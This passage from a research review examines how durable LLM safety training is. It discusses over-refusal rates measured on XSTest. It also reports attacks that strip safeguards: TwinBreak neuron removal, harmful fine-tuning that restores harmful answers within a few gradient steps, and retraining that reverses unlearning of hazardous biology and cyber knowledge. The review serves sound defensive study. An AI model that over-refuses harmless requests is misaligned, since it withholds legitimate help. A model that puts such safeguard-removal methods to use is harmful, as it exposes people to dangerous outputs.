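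There are several reasons to be cautious about the over-refusal figures. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko split the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, training on 150 and testing on the other 100. The drop from 5% to 1% is therefore a difference of four requests, on a test closely related to the training data. The rival methods also benefited from XSTest data, since Circuit Breaker trained on all of it and Deep Refusal on some. The scoring looks for typical refusal phrases, so it would miss nonsensical replies, which Circuit Breaker is known to produce. Deep Refusal's 48% is also much higher than the 28.5% that Xie and colleagues measured on a different mixture of requests. Deep Refusal probably does refuse too often, but it is unclear by how much.

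W-DOOR appears only in the tests on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. It lowered the success rate of disguised requests from 42% to 35%, while Addition by Subtraction lowered it to 13%. After TwinBreak removed neurons, W-DOOR's harm score was 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the undefended model and 0.23 for Addition by Subtraction. W-DOOR also refused 9% of the harmless requests, up from 2%. Combining recovery with a penalty is evidently not enough to make a model hard to alter.

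The DPO penalty is only part of what makes Addition by Subtraction work. On Gemma, DPO training without switching off any neurons lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and the same training with random neurons switched off lowered it to 0.50. Switching off the neurons the method selects lowered it to 0.23. The experiments don't include SFT on refusals with those same neurons switched off, so it's unclear whether the rejected answers were needed.

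The protection also has limits. When the attack removed three times as many neurons, the Llama 3 model's score rose from 0.11 to 0.25. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model still complied with 48% to 58% of requests that used persuasion or misrepresentation, down from over 90%. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test the protection against harmful fine-tuning.

### What further fine-tuning brings back

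Harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Their recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, although it often did somewhat better than the original. In 2026, *TamperBench* found the same weakness in much newer models.

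Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, but the effect varies greatly by dataset and model. The Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, to 15.4% after training on database queries, and to only 3.3% after training on school mathematics. A Gemma chat model stayed below 3% in all three cases. Recovery training reduced the loss of safety.

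A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can limit the damage by controlling the loss. Qi and colleagues used a loss that compares each token's probability with its probability under the original chat model. As a token becomes more likely than it was originally, the loss does less to raise its probability further, and this happens much sooner for the first five tokens than for later ones. With this loss, training on harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model still learned to summarise almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its mathematics score was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The method can't protect a model that people can download, because they can choose their own loss.

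In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether a penalty removes knowledge from a model. They use multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, on which guessing would score about 25%. After gradient ascent on text about these subjects, the Llama 3 chat model scored 37.6% in biology and 35.4% in cybersecurity. They then retrained it on a fifth of the same text, and the scores rose to 52.4% and 59.6%.

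They warn in their abstract that harmful behaviour can return after harmless fine-tuning, but in this experiment they retrained the models on hazardous text, so some of the rise could be new learning. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same retraining had very different effects on models that had unlearned the text in different ways. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, retraining raised biology scores by 5.6 points after unlearning with gradient ascent, but by only 0.9 after unlearning with CIR, an existing method that disrupts the model's internal representation of the facts.

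Li, Li and colleagues argue that gradient ascent often hides knowledge by changing parameters that previously did nothing to promote it. Suppose one parameter adds 3 to the score of a hazardous answer. Training could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could leave it unchanged and make a parameter that previously had no effect subtract 3. Both changes lower the score equally, but after the second, further training that disturbs the subtracting parameter brings the answer back. Their method therefore blocks changes to parameters that did not originally promote the hazardous text and protects those important for ordinary text.

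The explanation is plausible, but the method seems to have added little to the CIR loss it used in the Qwen tests. After retraining, it scored 31.5% in biology and 31.0% in cybersecurity, compared with 32.3% and 31.5% for CIR alone. Most of the durability seems to come from what the loss targets rather than from the added restrictions.

### Persistence in agents

Safety training lasted better in a study of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests that carried some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase the dose of a patient's medicine without giving the amount, and a careful agent asks for it instead of guessing.

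Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first to prefer safe behaviour and then to prefer helpful behaviour. Another model scored each for safety from 0 to 3. Persistence is the share of the safety gain that survives the second stage:

(S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful),

where S_both is the safety score after both stages, S_helpful the score after helpfulness training alone and S_safe the score after safety training alone. If these were 2.34, 1.5 and 2.5, persistence would be 0.84, which is the average Plaut found at both settings of β. In the reverse order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training.

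DPO's limit on drift from the reference model doesn't easily explain this, because the first stage had the same limit and changed the models much more. But Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The models also never learned to be both safe and helpful, even though the training data included examples of agents that were both.

The finding does not contradict the results on chat models, because safety here mostly meant taking care with a legitimate task. Such care can overlap with being helpful, whereas refusing a harmful request usually conflicts with it. Plaut notes that earlier studies of agents, which measured compliance with harmful requests, found that later training weakened safety. The second stage also used examples of helpful behaviour that were not chosen to undo the first stage. The finding is therefore evidence that some penalised behaviour does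 not return during ordinary further training, but not evidence about what would happen if someone tried to bring it back.
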